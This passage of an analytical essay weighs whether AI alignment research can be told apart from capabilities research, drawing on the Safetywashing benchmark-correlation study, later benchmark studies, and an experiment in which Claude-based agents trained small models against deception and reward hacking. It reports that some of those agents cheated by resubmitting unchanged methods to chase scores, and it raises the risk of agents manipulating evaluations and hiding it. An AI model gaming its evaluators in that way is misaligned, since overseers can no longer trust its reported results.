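In the same month, Kaufman interviewed Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) reports that Littman saw no value in work on long-term AI risk. He thought machines as intelligent as people were many conceptual breakthroughs away, and that researchers can't tell whether they are making progress if they can't test their deductions. Yet he described getting better at specifying what people care about as a great research problem, and he was working on it himself. He and Amodei could have supported many of the same projects while disagreeing about whether those projects would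 help with future systems.

One of Amodei's examples was learning from human comparisons, the method later used to train InstructGPT. Its success supports his claim that research on goals is useful in the present. But companies adopted it because it improved their products, so it's a poor example of research that they would neglect.

### Sorting research by its effects

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful words for properties of AI systems but confusing as labels for research. The effects of good research are hard to predict. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all life, and a breakthrough in understanding neural networks would probably also have many uses. Researchers also disagree about which effects are desirable, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Most machine learning research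 improves performance on some narrow task and fits neither label.

Ngo would rather judge a project by whether it addresses a system's worst behaviour instead of its average behaviour, and whether it helps explain what happens inside the system. He draws a comparison with computer security, where ordinary engineers would ideally make all software secure, but this seldom happens unless some team makes it the main priority. The comparison suggests that separate teams can be useful even when their subjects overlap.

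Another view is that advances in safety or alignment almost always speed up AI. When companies get better at making AI do what they want, they quickly use the improvement to release products and build tools for their own developers. A model that follows instructions well can also help someone build a dangerous one. People who hold this view may still accept that speed is not always bad, since powerful AI that arrived later might have much more spare computing power to exploit. They conclude that researchers have to consider who will use their results, because no technical topic is safe in itself.

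Researchers sometimes defend mixed projects by saying that they advance alignment more than capabilities. Nate Soares rejects this defence with a simple model. Suppose that aligning a very general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can work on 900 of these in parallel. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people help, because their steps must be done in order. If the AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that completed all 900 parallel person-years but brought the AI forward by two years would leave only 24 years, too few to solve any of the four problems.

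In this model, a favourable ratio isn't enough to justify a project. Whether real projects do this kind of harm depends on how much they speed up AI and how much of the remaining work has to happen in sequence. In Soares's example, one project that brings the AI forward by six months would do no harm, but three such projects would. He bases his belief in long sequential problems on the history of mathematics and physics, where he thinks progress has often had to wait for a new generation with better concepts. Nobody has measured how closely alignment research resembles those fields.

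### The Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace such arguments with measurement. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. Their method has three steps.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability in areas including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

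Next, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, and they called each model's value its capabilities score. The scores ran from 4.85 for the largest Mixtral model to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model.

Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. When no models tie, it is

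1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%. If five models have the same order on both lists except that two neighbours change places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 90%.

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
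| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat a model's rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

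For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues report that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. They recommend that safety researchers work on problems that will persist rather than those that larger models will solve anyway.

They also found that people could not reliably guess which tests would correlate with ability. For example, two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, correlated very differently with accuracy on one language test. The correlation was 95.5% for the *Brier score* but only 20.1% for *root mean squared calibration error*.

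Whether calibration looks like a separate property depends on which measure people choose. Suppose one model always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always states 100% and is right 95% of the time. A simple Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The first model gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 and the second gets 0.05. Lower is better, so the second model scores better, although it is overconfident and the first is perfectly calibrated. Calibration error instead compares confidence with average accuracy, so the first model scores better, with 0 against 0.05.

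### What follows from a high correlation?

A correlation across released models need not mean that greater ability improved the safety score, because a company with more money can both train a larger model and spend more on making it behave well. The study's 27 base models help test this explanation, since they had not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. Their correlations were 90.5% for QuALITY and 70.3% for ETHICS, so chatbot training can't be the main reason for the high figures. For jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% for base models and −31.4% for chat models. More capable base models tended to resist jailbreaks less, and later training appears to have weakened that link, so the figure for chat models partly reflects how developers had trained them by 2024.

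Developers had trained all the chat models to follow instructions, so comparing them also can't show how much this training achieved. InstructGPT showed that it can achieve a lot. But Ren and colleagues found that a few of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, which is some evidence on the other side.

A safety property may need work even when greater ability improves its score. If five models scored 10%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 18% on a safety test, in order of ability, the correlation would be 100%, yet the best model would fail 82% of the time. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this by also looking at how steeply scores rise with ability. But a property could improve quickly and still not be good enough by the time people need it. They respond to concerns about rare, dangerous failures by saying that if such failures persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks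 don't capture them. That seems right, but it is a reason to build better benchmarks rather than to leave the problem to general progress.

A test can have a strongly negative correlation with ability and still measure ability. WMDP tests knowledge and reverses the score, and its correlation with ability is about as strong as QuALITY's. It is hard to use for safetywashing only because more capable models score worse.

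Researchers could avoid much of the problem by comparing safety methods on one fixed model, so that a gain can't come from using a larger one. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to abandon such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. They give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions leave out the information needed to answer, to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −37.3% with ability. The other questions supply the information as a contrast, and scores on them had a correlation of 76.8% with ability. BBQ's designers had made the purpose of each part clear, but Google DeepMind still presented results on the contrast questions as evidence of safety.

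### Evidence from 2026

Rankings of 26 models give only rough correlations. If the models were an independent random sample, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0 to 70%, while the true correlation for QuALITY would be above about 75%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because eight of the 26 models belong to one family.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how misleading a small sample can be. They studied R-Judge, a test in which models read records of AI agents' actions and decide whether the behaviour was unsafe. The correlation between a model's general knowledge and the share of harmless records it recognised as harmless was 0.85 among the first nine models they tested, but 0.16 among 20 models.

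The choice of measure mattered here too. When the researchers also gave credit for recognising unsafe records, the correlation with knowledge was 0.71 for the same 20 models. On R-Judge's official score, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They confirm the problem with BBQ, since accuracy on it ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new models. Tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as well as two tests of the same ability, but safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly.

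*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar result for eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variation, and three explained 77%. Models that did well on the other refusal tests tended to do badly on the one that measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. Somebody therefore has to decide how many needless refusals to accept for each harmful request refused.

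A single component explained about 71% of the variation in ability scores. Set against that, these results suggest that ability has something close to a common scale and safety doesn't, though the statistical methods differ. A likely reason is that safety depends on more than the model, including who uses it, and a correlation between two of the model's scores can't show that. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the same capability that lets a model teach chemistry also lets it help somebody cause harm.

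### Capable models as alignment researchers

Research on goals also depends on capability because researchers can use capable models as tools. In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

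Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

so raising a score from 40% to 70%, where 100% is perfect, closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is 0, so the agents could not neglect a benchmark.

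The agents could see the names of these benchmarks but not the test questions, and they didn't know that another benchmark was held back. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This setup holds the model constant and checks its abilities, as safety comparisons should. But the check covers only three abilities and could miss a small loss.

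For all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on the benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because each person had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' result also benefited from luck, since it was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

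In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% in simulated conversations, while the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some training in good behaviour. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the same kind of score that the researchers reported, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would behave outside the ten problems.

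A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to score well might manipulate the evaluation and hide that it had done so. They did not test whether the improvements persist through long training on other tasks.

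In this experiment, people chose the bad behaviours and the benchmarks, and the agents looked for ways to improve the scores. Specifying a goal was therefore separated from pursuing it even within alignment research. The researchers recommend a similar division of work in future, with people also refining the methods that agents find.

### When no benchmark can decide

The arrangement works only if people can recognise success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the two kinds of research differ most in this respect. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure it and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so they test stand-ins, such as honesty in an experiment, and must judge what the results imply. If people systematically misjudge such work, training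 agents to win their approval will leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice.

Combining many results is another problem. Suppose each of five tests would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵) if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they all have the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents that share training data and methods to make the same errors more often than human researchers do.

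Chen and colleagues largely agree. They chose failures that benchmarks can measure, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge. They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Amodei feared much the same lag in 2017.

The experiment doesn't refute Soares's argument either, since he already thinks people can share work such as trying many short experiments at once. The agents mostly varied known approaches. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When the researchers required more originality on two problems, the resulting method did much better in simulated conversations on one problem and worse on the other. Nobody has yet shown that such agents can shorten the sequence of new concepts that Soares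 thinks alignment needs.

### Choosing and funding projects

Ren and colleagues say that researchers can describe capabilities work as safety research to appeal to funders, and that people often accept work as safety research just because a safety team did it. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

One critic of Ngo would instead define alignment research as any project whose main aim is to make AI systems aligned. Ngo objects that even a careful reader of a paper could not then tell whether it counted without learning about its author. Grants would also tend to go to people who professed the right motives. The critic agrees that funders should judge proposals by their likely usefulness, and says he means the definition as advice to researchers about what to aim for.

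Funders don't need a sharp line between capabilities and goals, because they have to compare proposals rather than classify all research. Following Amodei's argument, they could ask whether companies would pay for the work anyway. Companies have an obvious reason to produce answers that customers prefer, and less reason to look for a rare failure that no customer has noticed. A project that looks for such failures could deserve a grant even if it also made models somewhat more capable.

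An imprecise distinction between work on capabilities and work on goals is less useful to someone deciding whether to publish a method that might bring dangerous AI closer. If Soares is right, the lost time can outweigh the benefit even when the method helps alignment more than most projects do. That person needs an estimate of how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive because of the method, and no benchmark measures that.
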